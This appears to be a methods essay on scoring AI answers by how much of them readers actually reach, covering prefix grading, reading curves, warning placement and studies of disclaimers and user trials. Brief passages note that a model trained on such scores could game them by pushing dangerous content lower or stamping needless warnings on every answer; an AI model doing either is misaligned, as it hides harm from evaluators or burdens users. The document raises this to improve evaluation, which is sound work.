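Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves on Sunday. The answer is: "The last train leaves at 23:40. On Sundays, though, it leaves at 22:10. A ticket costs £6." A grader who sees the whole text might give the sentences 3, 6 and 1 points. If 100%, 60% and 50% of readers reach them, the formula gives 3 + 3.6 + 0.5, or 7.1. (These numbers are also invented.)

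But 40% of the readers leave with the wrong time. The first sentence is worth 3 points only to someone who reads the second. By itself, it deserves 0 as an answer to this question. Prefix grading handles this by treating each prefix as a complete text. The three prefixes might get grades of 0, 9 and 10, and the score is their average over the readers who stop at each one:

**0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.9**

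An evaluator who thinks a wrong time is worse than no answer can give the first prefix a negative grade. A grade of −5 lowers the score to 3.9.

The original formula still works if *v(i)* is the change in grade when passage *i* is added, rather than the passage's value on its own. Those changes are 0, 9 and 1, and 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 is again 5.9. The second sentence is now worth 9 because it gives the right time and corrects a misleading impression. If the two sentences swapped places, their values would change, so the evaluator would have to regrade the answer in its new order.

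Order can matter even to people who read everything. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model rewrite 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes so that the same events appeared in a false order. In one example, Mike's violence came before Amy's outing with John, but the rewritten version makes the outing appear to provoke it.

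Four methods that check a text one fact or sentence at a time could barely separate the false versions from the true ones. All four had an AUROC below 57, where 50 is chance, and FActScore was at about 50. GPT-4o mini did better when it judged the whole text, but reached only 64. A new method that also checks the order of events beat the fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%.

The mould answers have a mild form of this problem. Someone who follows A or C line by line applies the bleach before reaching the advice on ventilation. Giving all three answers a score of 10 on full text therefore assumes that people read to the end before they start cleaning.

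### How to grade an unfinished answer

Prefix grading takes more work because an answer with five passages needs five grades instead of one. The last is the ordinary full-text grade, so the evaluator gets both scores from the same run.

Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) use this kind of labelling for mathematics in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*. They split a solution into steps and label every partial solution as correct or incorrect. In one five-step solution, the mistake is in the third step, so the first two partial solutions are correct and the other three are incorrect. A helpfulness score needs to measure more than correctness, because a partial solution can be correct without answering the question.

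An AI judge can also grade openings for helpfulness. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tiny models that run on devices such as smartwatches and immediately write the first four to eight words of an answer, which a large model in the cloud then continues. GPT-4o scored the tiny models' short outputs on their own, from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, relevance, correctness, clarity and informativeness. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores, but the check was small, with ten people scoring ten outputs each.

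Cheng and colleagues told the judge not to penalise short or cut-off text, which is fair when the model's job is to start an answer. For prefix grading, the judge should still ignore an abrupt ending, but it should mark down missing or misleading content, because a reader who stops there gets nothing more. It should also see only the prefix, because the rest of the answer may lead it to overlook a bad opening.

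The watch system also produces the kind of correction that causes trouble for the simple sum. In fewer than 8.4% of queries, the opening was so poor that the cloud model had to correct it. The 15 people in a user study strongly preferred a smooth or humorous recovery to one that began with the word "Correction". With any of these recoveries, the full text could get a high grade even though someone who glanced at the watch and looked away would have read only the faulty opening.

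Ordinary reward models are unreliable for grading prefixes, though using them might take less work because they already turn text into a number. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how well their scores predict which of two answers is better. Scores taken halfway through the answers predicted this correctly 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for scores taken at the end. A new training method raised the halfway accuracy to as much as 89% without lowering the accuracy at the end.

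That method trains the model to forecast the final score. Nikulkov warns that such a forecast does not measure the quality of the prefix itself. After the first sentence of the train answer, a good forecaster might expect a correction and give a high score, even though the 40% of readers who stop there have the wrong time.

Other studies have found a closer link between partial and final scores. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which tested 50 requests, the correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 by the third. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports 0.81 after the first 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Some of those answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical, which raises the correlation. Both studies scored the shortened text as if it were an answer, which may be why their results look better than Nikulkov's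 halfway figures.

Training on shortened answers can work too. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on only the start of each answer. With one dataset, a model trained on the first 40% of each answer had 76.4% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full answers. With only the first quarter, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Qi and colleagues warn that training this way may improve test results while moving models further from what people value.

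These results suggest that an answer with a good start is usually good throughout, though part of the correlation may come from raters who skipped the endings. Prefix grading is mainly meant to catch the exceptions, such as a good opening with a false last line or a bad opening that the next sentence corrects, and a high average correlation doesn't help much with those.

### What to divide the score by

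A score of 7.2 is hard to interpret without a maximum. The evaluator can divide it by the full-text total, which is 10 in the mould example, or by the score of the best possible order. When the curve falls from top to bottom, the best order puts the most valuable passages first. In the mould example, that order is method, ventilation, warning, drying, prevention, which scores 7.5. Swapping ventilation and warning gives the same score.

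The table also includes a steeper invented curve, where 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of readers reach the five passages. The best possible score with this curve is 5.65.

| Curve and answer | Score | Divided by full-text total | Divided by best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First curve, A | 7.2 | 72% | 96% |
| First curve, B | 5.0 | 50% | 67% |
| First curve, C | 7.1 | 71% | 95% |
| Steep curve, A | 5.45 | 55% | 96% |
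| Steep curve, B | 2.4 | 24% | 42% |
| Steep curve, C | 4.65 | 47% | 82% |

Dividing by the full-text total gives the share of the available value that the average reader receives. For A, that share drops from 72% to 55% when readers are less patient. Dividing instead by the score for the best order gives A 96% on both curves, because its order is close to the best possible and rearranging the text would not stop impatient readers from leaving.

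The total should cover everything a good answer needs, including anything this answer leaves out. Otherwise, an answer with only the method would have a full-text total of 4 and a reader-weighted score of 4, giving it 100%. Against the complete list, which totals 10, it gets 40%. The best order should also use the complete list.

Dividing by the best order's score can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose the best possible score is 7.5 on one question and 2 on another. System X scores 7.2 and 1, and system Y scores 6 and 2. X has the higher average, 4.1 to 4.0. After division, X has 96% and 50%, an average of 73%, while Y has 80% and 100%, an average of 90%.

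Jeunen and colleagues proved that such reversals can happen with DCG. On a large recommendation platform, they also found that the undivided score closely followed the results of live use over time, while the divided score did not. They measured value in the same unit throughout, such as the number of likes. Checklist points are different, because an expert may write twice as many items for one question as for another without thinking the first question twice as important.

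Dividing an AI answer's score by the total for the complete checklist is therefore reasonable, because it gives every question the same maximum. It also changes how much each question counts, so the evaluator should choose the divisor before seeing which system benefits. Carterette calls the subject "somewhat thorny", since dividing makes scores easier to average but a less direct measure of what a user gained. The percentage of the best order, reported separately, can still show a writer or developer whether rearranging an answer would help.

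### One fixed curve or a curve for each answer

A fixed curve applies the same reading behaviour to every answer. It is easy to apply and check, and the evaluator doesn't have to show each new answer to a group of readers. The evaluator should define the curve by the number of words read, because if it were based on passage numbers, splitting a paragraph in two would change the score.

A fixed curve also lowers the score of an answer with a slow start. Suppose a model adds an introduction to answer A. The introduction is worth 0 points and is the same length as one of the other passages, so every useful passage moves down one place. If 25% of readers reach the new sixth position, the score falls from 7.2 to 5.6, while the full-text score stays at 10.

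A fixed curve doesn't account for how people respond to what they read. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls it unrealistic to assume a constant chance of continuing, because someone who has found a very relevant document may stop sooner. Some search measures include this effect, such as expected reciprocal rank, in which a more relevant result makes the user more likely to stop there.

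Fitting a curve to each answer solves that problem but can favor an answer that delays what readers want. Suppose people who open answer B keep reading because they still haven't found the method, and 100%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of them reach the five passages. B then scores 8.65 and beats A, which still has 7.2. B's readers did get more of the information, but only because they had to read further to find the part they wanted.

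The expected rate of gain accounts for that extra reading. The average reader of A reads 3.1 passages, which is the sum of the shares in its curve, and gains 2.3 points per passage. The average reader of B reads 4.5 passages and gains 1.9 points per passage, so A is ahead again. An evaluator who uses fitted curves should publish this rate or the reading time next to the total.

Fitting a separate curve for each answer would also take almost 400 readers per answer for a 5-point margin of error, or nearly 400,000 readings for 1,000 answers. A sensible compromise is to fit one curve for each combination of question type, answer length and display, then check it on answers not used in the fitting. If different groups of readers have their own curves, the evaluator can run the same formula once for each group.

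### Readers who jump around

Some people read the first lines, skip the middle and look at the end. For them, S(i) is the chance of reading passage *i*, and it doesn't have to fall steadily from one passage to the next. Suppose the chances for the five passages are 90%, 50%, 30%, 40% and 70%. Answer A scores 6.7, B scores 5.6 and C scores 5.5. B now beats C because B's method is at the end, where many of these readers look. A has the best order for them, with the method first and a 2-point passage last.

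If the passages' values add up, the formula is still correct for people who jump around. Each passage contributes its value times the share of people who read it, whatever else they read, so the evaluator needs only the five percentages.

Prefix grading no longer works, however, because these readers don't read prefixes. Someone may read only the first and fifth passages. Five passages can form 31 different selections, even ignoring reading order, and each may need its own grade.

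The percentages for single passages also don't show how many people read both passages in a pair. If 50% read the second passage and 40% read the fourth, the share who read both could be anything from 0 to 40%. When one of those passages corrects the other, the evaluator needs records of individual readers. Chang and colleagues have published such records, though these are subject to the limits of webcam tracking.

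### When the curve is too uncertain to pick a winner

The next table applies several top-down curves to the mould answers. The last curve is the same as the first, except that 90% of readers reach the second passage instead of 80%.

| Curve | Share reaching each passage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finishes | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First invented curve | 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
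| DCG weights | 100%, 63%, 50%, 43%, 39% | 6.97 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| Constant 80% chance of continuing | 100%, 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% | 7.57 | 5.74 | 7.40 |
| Steep invented curve | 100%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% | 5.45 | 2.4 | 4.65 |
| More readers reach passage 2 | 100%, 90%, 60%, 40%, 30% | 7.4 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

B comes last on every curve that falls, so an evaluator can reject B's order without knowing exactly how people read. The ranking of A and C is much less certain. If the rest of the curve stays the same, they tie when 85% of readers reach the second passage, and C wins when more do.

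An error of five points is easy to make. Suppose the first curve came from 100 readers. Of these, 20 stopped after the first passage and would gain 2 points more from A. Another 30 stopped after the third or fourth and would gain 1 point more from C. The other 50 would gain the same from both. On average, A leads by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so either answer could be ahead. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 420 readers.

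Webcam errors can all point in the same direction, and adding more readers would not remove such errors. A curve based on mouse position is less trustworthy for short answers. Chang and colleagues found that mouse and gaze positions agreed well for medium and long answers, where people had to move the mouse to scroll, but only weakly for short ones.

An evaluator can handle this by scoring the answers on every curve that fits the data and naming a winner only if it leads on all or nearly all of them. The point values need the same check. If an expert gives the warning 3 points instead of 2, C beats A by 8.1 to 7.5 on the original curve. Raising the warning's value by only 0.15 points is enough to put C ahead.

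## Warnings, hazardous content and where they sit

The order of the text in an AI answer affects the risk of accidental harm, because a well-meaning reader may follow an instruction and miss the warning that belongs to it. Order makes almost no difference to deliberate misuse, since someone who sets out to do harm will read or copy whatever helps.

### Why one reading curve is not enough

Someone who asks how to remove bathroom mould may read the method and start scrubbing without finishing the answer. Whether they get hurt depends partly on whether the warning came before they stopped reading, so an evaluator who wants to predict accidents needs a realistic reading curve.

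A person who plans to misuse an answer has good reason to read to the end. A dangerous passage in the tenth paragraph is as useful to them as the same passage in the first, but reader-weighted grading would discount it. On the invented curve from the mould example, a passage in fifth place counts for only 30% of its value. Developers also train models on such grades, and a model could improve its score by moving dangerous material further down instead of removing it.

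For misuse, every passage should therefore count in full, as in full-text grading. Current practice is already close to this. For example, Anthropic flagged replies from Fable 5.1 for the practical detail that followed a refusal. A steep reading curve would have made many of those replies look safe, because the refusal is the part that everyone reads.

A warning can prevent an accident, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, so it shouldn't offset dangerous content in a misuse grade.

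No single curve works for both misuse and accidents. A flat curve at 100% is right for misuse, but it assumes that every reader sees every warning, so the score leaves out accidents caused by missed warnings. A falling curve accounts for those accidents but discounts dangerous text near the end. The same answer can reach both people who would misuse it and people who would miss a warning, so an evaluator may need to give it two harmlessness grades.

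Well-meaning people also sometimes copy text without reading it closely. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and logged 77 people as they used it to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The people who relied on it too heavily often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial work of understanding the task. If such a person copies only the paragraph with the method, they will miss a warning placed elsewhere in the answer.

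### The unwarned share

The unwarned share is the share of readers who read a risky instruction but not the warning that belongs to it. If people read in order and the warning comes after the instruction, the calculation is simple:

**Unwarned share = share who read the instruction − share who read the warning**

When the warning comes before the method, as in answers B and C, the unwarned share is zero because nobody reaches the method without passing the warning. Answer A has the method first and the warning last, so its unwarned share is 100% − 30%, or 70%.

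Yet A beats C on the reader-weighted helpfulness score, 7.2 to 7.1. The score adds points for everyone who reads the method and everyone who reads the warning, whether or not they are the same people. Giving the warning more points would put C ahead but would not solve this problem. If the method in A moved to fourth place and the warning stayed last, the warning would still earn 0.6 points, even though the unwarned share would fall from 70% to 10%.

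Prefix grading can account for the danger by giving a lower grade to any prefix that includes the method without the warning. A deduction of 0.15 points for each unwarned reader would put C ahead of A, while B would need a deduction of more than 3.1 points to overtake A. The ranking then depends on a deduction that the evaluator has to choose and that can't be seen in the total. Reporting the unwarned share separately lets other people see the danger and decide how much it matters.

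Some unwarned readers will avoid harm because they already know not to mix bleach with other cleaners, and some warned readers will ignore the warning. Suppose 40% of unwarned readers and 80% of warned readers take the precaution. The table shows the results for these invented rates.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the method | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| Read the method without the warning | 70% | 0% | 0% |
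| Read the method and don't take the precaution | 48% | 6% | 16% |
| The same group as a share of those who read the method | 48% | 20% | 20% |
| Reader-weighted helpfulness | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

B has the fewest people at risk, but only because most of its readers never find the method, and an empty answer would have none. The unwarned share therefore needs to appear next to a helpfulness score, or an evaluator could reward answers for being hard to use.

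The simple subtraction also fails when people jump around, like the readers in the earlier example whose chances of reading the five passages are 90%, 50%, 30%, 40% and 70%. In answer A, 90% of them read the method and 70% read the warning. Between 60% and 70% must have read both, so 20% to 30% read the method without the warning. The same calculation gives 30% to 60% for B and at most 10% for C. B had no unwarned readers before but now has the most, because many of these people skip to the end, where its method is.

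Some people also start work while they are still reading. If half of the 30% who finish answer A have already applied the bleach when they reach the warning, the share who started without seeing the warning rises from 70% to 85%.

A better answer would put the warning inside the method, for example by telling the reader to apply the bleach by itself and never with another cleaner. The opening passage would then be worth 6 points. If ventilation, drying and prevention followed in that order, the answer would score 8.6, and almost nobody would read the method without the warning. This assumes the slightly longer opening doesn't put readers off.

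### Experiments with product labels

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested where to place warnings on consumer products and in written instructions. Many of these experiments recorded what people did, which is better evidence than a survey about what they would do.

*Hazard Communication* (Sattler, Lippy and Jordan, 1997), a review for the US workplace safety regulator, describes a set of experiments that gave people a laboratory task and checked whether they put on a mask and gloves. It reports that compliance was highest when the warning came before the instructions. When the warning came at the end, people complied only if they happened to see it before starting. A line at the top telling people to read everything first had an effect between the two, not significantly different from either. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson,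 2002) cites papers from 1985 and 1987 that Wogalter co-wrote as evidence for putting warnings before instructions.

For Strawbridge's 1986 thesis, *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, 195 people each had to use a consumer product. The warning section was at the top, middle or bottom of the label, with or without highlighting. It opened with either the critical information or a superfluous statement placed before it. In a control version, the label had no warning section and the critical information was in the directions.

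Only the superfluous statement affected compliance. People began the warning section but stopped before the part that mattered. The unwarned share measures the same kind of loss, but here it happened inside the warning itself. An evaluator who marks a warning as "read" when someone has seen its first line would miss this loss.

The finding that position had no effect is weaker evidence. If the 13 versions had equal numbers of people, each position had 60, and comparing groups that small can easily miss a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Compliance was low throughout. The best rate was 37% according to the thesis but 47% according to the conference paper's abstract. If each version had 15 people, 47% would be 7 people, but no whole number of people gives 37%, so the thesis figure may combine several versions.

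J. Paul Frantz, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, tested whether safety information works better inside the directions. According to Pobojewski's *Product warning labels*, Frantz told 80 students that the study was about background music and household tasks. He then filmed them with a hidden camera as they unclogged a sink with a mock drain cleaner and put a mock wood sealant on a plant stand.

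Sattler and colleagues report that moving an instruction from the precautions to the directions raised the share of people who read it from 37% to 89%, and the share who complied from 48% to 83%. Pobojewski writes that reading "more than doubled", from 48% to 82%. Those figures don't show a doubling, but Sattler's reading figures do, so the article probably gives the compliance figures by mistake.

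When the precautions were in a separate section, more people took them than read them, so some must have acted on what they already knew. Telling people to "open a window" rather than to use the product in a well-ventilated area more than doubled compliance. Compliance with labels that put explicit precautions in the directions was six times that with the original labels. An unwarned share of zero therefore means much less if the warning is vague.

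A warning on the object itself is hard to miss. In a later study by Frantz and others (2000), 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. But people can notice a warning and still ignore it. A 1993 study tested three label designs for a portable heater. The label that users had to handle before using the heater attracted the most attention, but none of the three made people behave more safely.

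Wogalter and colleagues call the findings on where to place a warning in instructions equivocal, because some studies favour putting it before the instructions and others inside them. These findings can be reconciled, because both placements let people read the warning before they do the dangerous thing, while a warning at the end or in a separate section often does not. The review concludes more broadly that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space.

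Making a warning larger does not make up for placing it away from the instructions. Sattler and colleagues describe an experiment in which more people followed a warning inside the instructions than one on a nearby sign with over 40 times the area. People under time pressure, with someone evaluating them, complied less often. The review also includes a 1984 survey of about 400 articles, which concluded that no feature of label design had any known relation to safer behaviour or fewer injuries. Frantz's later results count against that conclusion, but the heater test and the low compliance in Strawbridge's experiment show that it was partly right.

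### What carries over to chat answers

Frantz found that people using a product label scanned for the part that helped with their task and filtered out the rest. People who ask a chatbot for instructions also want to get something done. If the answer ends with a paragraph headed "Safety notes", much like a label with a separate warning section, they may skip that paragraph for the same reason.

The advice to put a warning next to the step it concerns probably carries over well, because anyone who reads the step has the warning in front of them, whatever the exact shape of the reading curve. It would also help people who copy one paragraph or jump between headings.

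Strawbridge's result for the position of warnings is a poor guide to chat answers. A person holding a bottle can see much of the label at a glance, while the end of a long chat answer may be several screens away, so moving a warning to the bottom could matter much more in a chat than on a bottle.

The compliance rates from the label studies do not transfer to chatbot answers either. Many of those studies used students, who had to do the task straight away in a laboratory. Chatbot users may do the task days later, ask a follow-up question or keep the answer open while they work. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how moving a specific hazard warning within a chatbot answer affects what people do.

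### How often AI answers carry disclaimers

Recent research on AI answers mostly concerns disclaimers, which are general statements about the source, such as "I am not a doctor". They caution the reader about the whole answer, unlike hazard warnings, which say what not to do. Estimates of how common disclaimers are depend heavily on what researchers count.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 15 or so language models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

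The starting figure comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the figures for later years mix models from several companies. But the drop also appears within OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust. This is an outsider's explanation, and the counts cannot confirm it.

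Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted it separately from disclaimers. The study collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, with each case written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. An AI judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers and a not-a-doctor disclaimer in 11%. The table shows how much some of the models differed when the message came from a patient.

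| Model | Advises consulting a professional | Includes a not-a-doctor disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 99% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol can appear never to warn patients or always to warn them, depending on whether one counts only disclaimers or also referrals. The overall 85% rate of advice to consult a professional may be somewhat high. In the answers that people also checked, they found such advice in 74%, while the judge found it in 85%. The human coders often disagreed about what counted.

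These studies sent questions directly to the models, so they leave out any standing notice that a chatbot's website displays. Their disclaimer rates also count a referral in the last line of an answer the same as one in the first, and neither paper reports how many readers would have reached the referral.

In one part of the audit, Flathers and colleagues took position into account by searching for suitable conditions or cautions near each mention of certain treatments. They searched the line containing the mention, the two lines before it, the line after and the nearest heading above. For benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that can cause dependence, 539 of 541 answers had a dependence warning, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. For deep brain stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder, 382 of 408 answers reserved it for illness that had not responded to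 other treatment.

Most readers who saw these treatments named would therefore have had a caution close by. A keyword search cannot show whether the caution was clear, and a reader could still stop just before reaching it. Still, evaluators can easily use the search to estimate what share of readers saw a treatment but no warning, without tracking anyone's reading, and they could do the same for other hazards.

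### Whether disclaimers change what people do

In the best recent test, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students each read three ambiguous cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. After each choice, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other diagnosis. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

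The result doesn't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change. Students in both groups rarely followed the AI's advice, which left little room for a notice to make them more careful. People with no medical training might react differently.

In a larger experiment, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen (*AI talking science*). A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information. People's existing attitudes mattered more. The experiment measured opinions, so it cannot show whether anyone would have used the sunscreen differently.

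In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate 15 medical chatbot replies, seven of which had a disclaimer. For those seven, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7%. The highest figure was for a reply that wrongly described heartburn as never dangerous, so people may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad. The replies also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect.

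Only one of these studies varied where the disclaimer appeared. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Placement had no significant effect on the ratings, which averaged 3.26 for the top, 3.23 for small type at the end and 3.40 for bold type at the end.

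But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 on average, almost the same as people who saw one. The question is therefore a poor measure of the disclaimer's influence, and the study would provide very little evidence about position whatever its averages were.

Together, these experiments give good reason to doubt that a general disclaimer makes people much more careful, but they do not show that specific hazard warnings fail. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives the reader nothing to do except check everything, while "open a window" names one easy action. Frantz's results suggest that this difference matters a lot. An evaluator who counts general disclaimers as warnings could report an unwarned share of zero for an answer that never mentions the hazard.

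### The case against always warning first

Putting every warning at the top would bring the unwarned share to zero for people who read in order, but in answer C, 20% of readers stop after the warning and never see the method. Some of them may look for it elsewhere and find instructions with no warning, and C's unwarned share would not include them.

A general warning at the top can also keep people from reading a specific one. In Strawbridge's experiment, a superfluous opening statement made people stop reading before the critical information. A chatbot repeats that layout when it opens with three sentences about not being a professional and only then mentions the dangerous mixture.

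Familiarity with a product can also lead people to overlook its warnings. Sattler and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 students used hammers with warning labels and none noticed the labels. They also cite a review that found seven studies in which familiarity with a product made people less likely to notice, read or obey its warnings. One explanation is that people see a product as less dangerous each time they use it without trouble. Chatbot users may likewise learn to skip a standard opening after hundreds of harmless answers.

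The evidence for this is indirect, because those studies looked at familiar products more than at repeated warnings. Familiarity also seems to matter less when the danger is obvious. In one of the studies, people said they would look for warnings on very hazardous products, such as pesticides, however well they knew them. Todkar suggests that AI users had stopped noticing warnings at the top, but the averages, 3.11 with those warnings and 3.12 with no disclaimer, neither support nor refute this.

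Warnings are more useful when they appear mainly in risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* measured how often each model's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, the two rates were almost unrelated across the ten cases, so a user could not have relied on the disclaimer to identify risky answers. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

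An evaluator can measure over-warning much as Anthropic measures over-refusal, by asking harmless questions and counting the answers that open with an unnecessary warning. Without that check, a model could get a perfect unwarned share by putting the same warning at the top of every answer. If a hazard is serious and immediate, such as mixing the wrong cleaners, a few words inside the step protect readers without adding much to read. A warning about a minor risk, such as a faded towel, can come after the method, even if many people never read that far.

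## What full-text and reader-weighted grades each get wrong

An answer can include every warning it needs, and many readers can still miss them. In trials of ordinary helpfulness, people similarly get much less from AI models than the models' own scores suggest. No published study appears to have directly compared full-text and reader-weighted grading, so the comparison here relies on these trials, on what is known about costs and errors, and on worked examples.

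### What people get from a capable model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that measured the gap for medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered.

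When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

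The 94.9% figure is like a full-text grade because a response passed if it named a relevant condition anywhere. The table shows where those conditions were lost.

| Model | Named by the model, given the full scenario | Named in the chat with a participant | Named in the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
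| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 69% of chats mentioned a relevant condition, so 26 points of the loss happened before people had one to read. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers checked, the first message gave only part of the necessary information.

At least another 34 points were lost between the chat and the final answer. Some participants may have skipped the sentence that named the condition, but Bean and colleagues did not record what participants read. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they may instead have read every suggestion but been unable to tell which were right.

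The models date from 2024, but one of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models for triage suggest the same problems remain.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar gap with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 25 percentage points apart by themselves. When people used them to answer the same questions, the difference was 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question without help. A company choosing between the two models could decide differently depending on which figures it used.

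Reading can explain only some of these failures. The researchers looked at more than 300 chats in which the user got the question wrong, even though GPT-4o was right every time when given the exact question. GPT-4o told the user the correct answer in 36% of these chats. In the rest, which no reading curve could have predicted, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a detail.

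Doctors also leave out good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. Their plans were better with AI than with conventional resources, but they omitted many of the chatbot's appropriate recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Plans that included all of the chatbot's recommendations would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and the chatbot's advice. In another recent trial, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI help improved physicians' diagnoses but did not clearly make them better than the AI's own.

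A physician may omit a recommendation because they missed it, disagreed with it or thought it too obvious to write down. So these trials give good evidence that a model's own score overstates what people get from the model, but only weak evidence that a reading curve would fix the problem. None of them tested the effect of moving a fact within an answer, which is the one change full-text grading is certain to miss.

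### Repeating the grades and paying for them

Full-text grading can be fairly repeatable when the checklist is specific. Wu and colleagues had an AI judge match treatment plans to lists of specific medical actions. The judge's agreement with physicians was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.78 between physicians. Preference votes are less repeatable. In PreferRead, raters chose the same answer as the original rater 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

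A reader-weighted score uses the same marks, so it has the same errors, and it averages those errors out less well because a few early facts carry most of the weight. Suppose an answer has five equally important facts and the judge's mistakes on them are independent. With the first invented curve from the mould example (100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%), the score is about as noisy as an unweighted score based on 4.3 facts, and with the steep curve that falls to 2.7 facts. Evaluators could compensate by testing more questions.

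A fixed weighting curve adds no noise between runs because the weights stay the same. But if the weights are wrong, they are wrong in every run, so repeating the test would not reveal the error.

The cost of reader-weighted grading depends mostly on how many curves an evaluator needs. PreferRead's raters earned 15 cents per answer read. At that rate, a separate curve for each of 1,000 answers, with 400 readers per answer, would cost $60,000 before website fees. If similar answers shared curves, 20 curves with 400 readings each would cost $1,200. Full-text grading by an AI judge needs no readers.

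Trials with real users can be cheaper than they sound. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although staff time and software would add a good deal.

Simulated users are cheaper still, but they are a doubtful substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. Chang, Anderson and Hofman did better by training a simulator on real chats. On questions it had not seen, its accuracy correlated with that of real users at 0.63 to 0.65, up from about 0.4 before training. But the simulator learned what people type and which option they pick, and it would need different data to learn where they stop reading.

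### What a model learns from each grade

Developers train models on grades like these, so a flaw in the grade can affect how the model writes. Training on full-text grades rewards a model for adding facts that few people will reach, but not for moving the key fact to the top.

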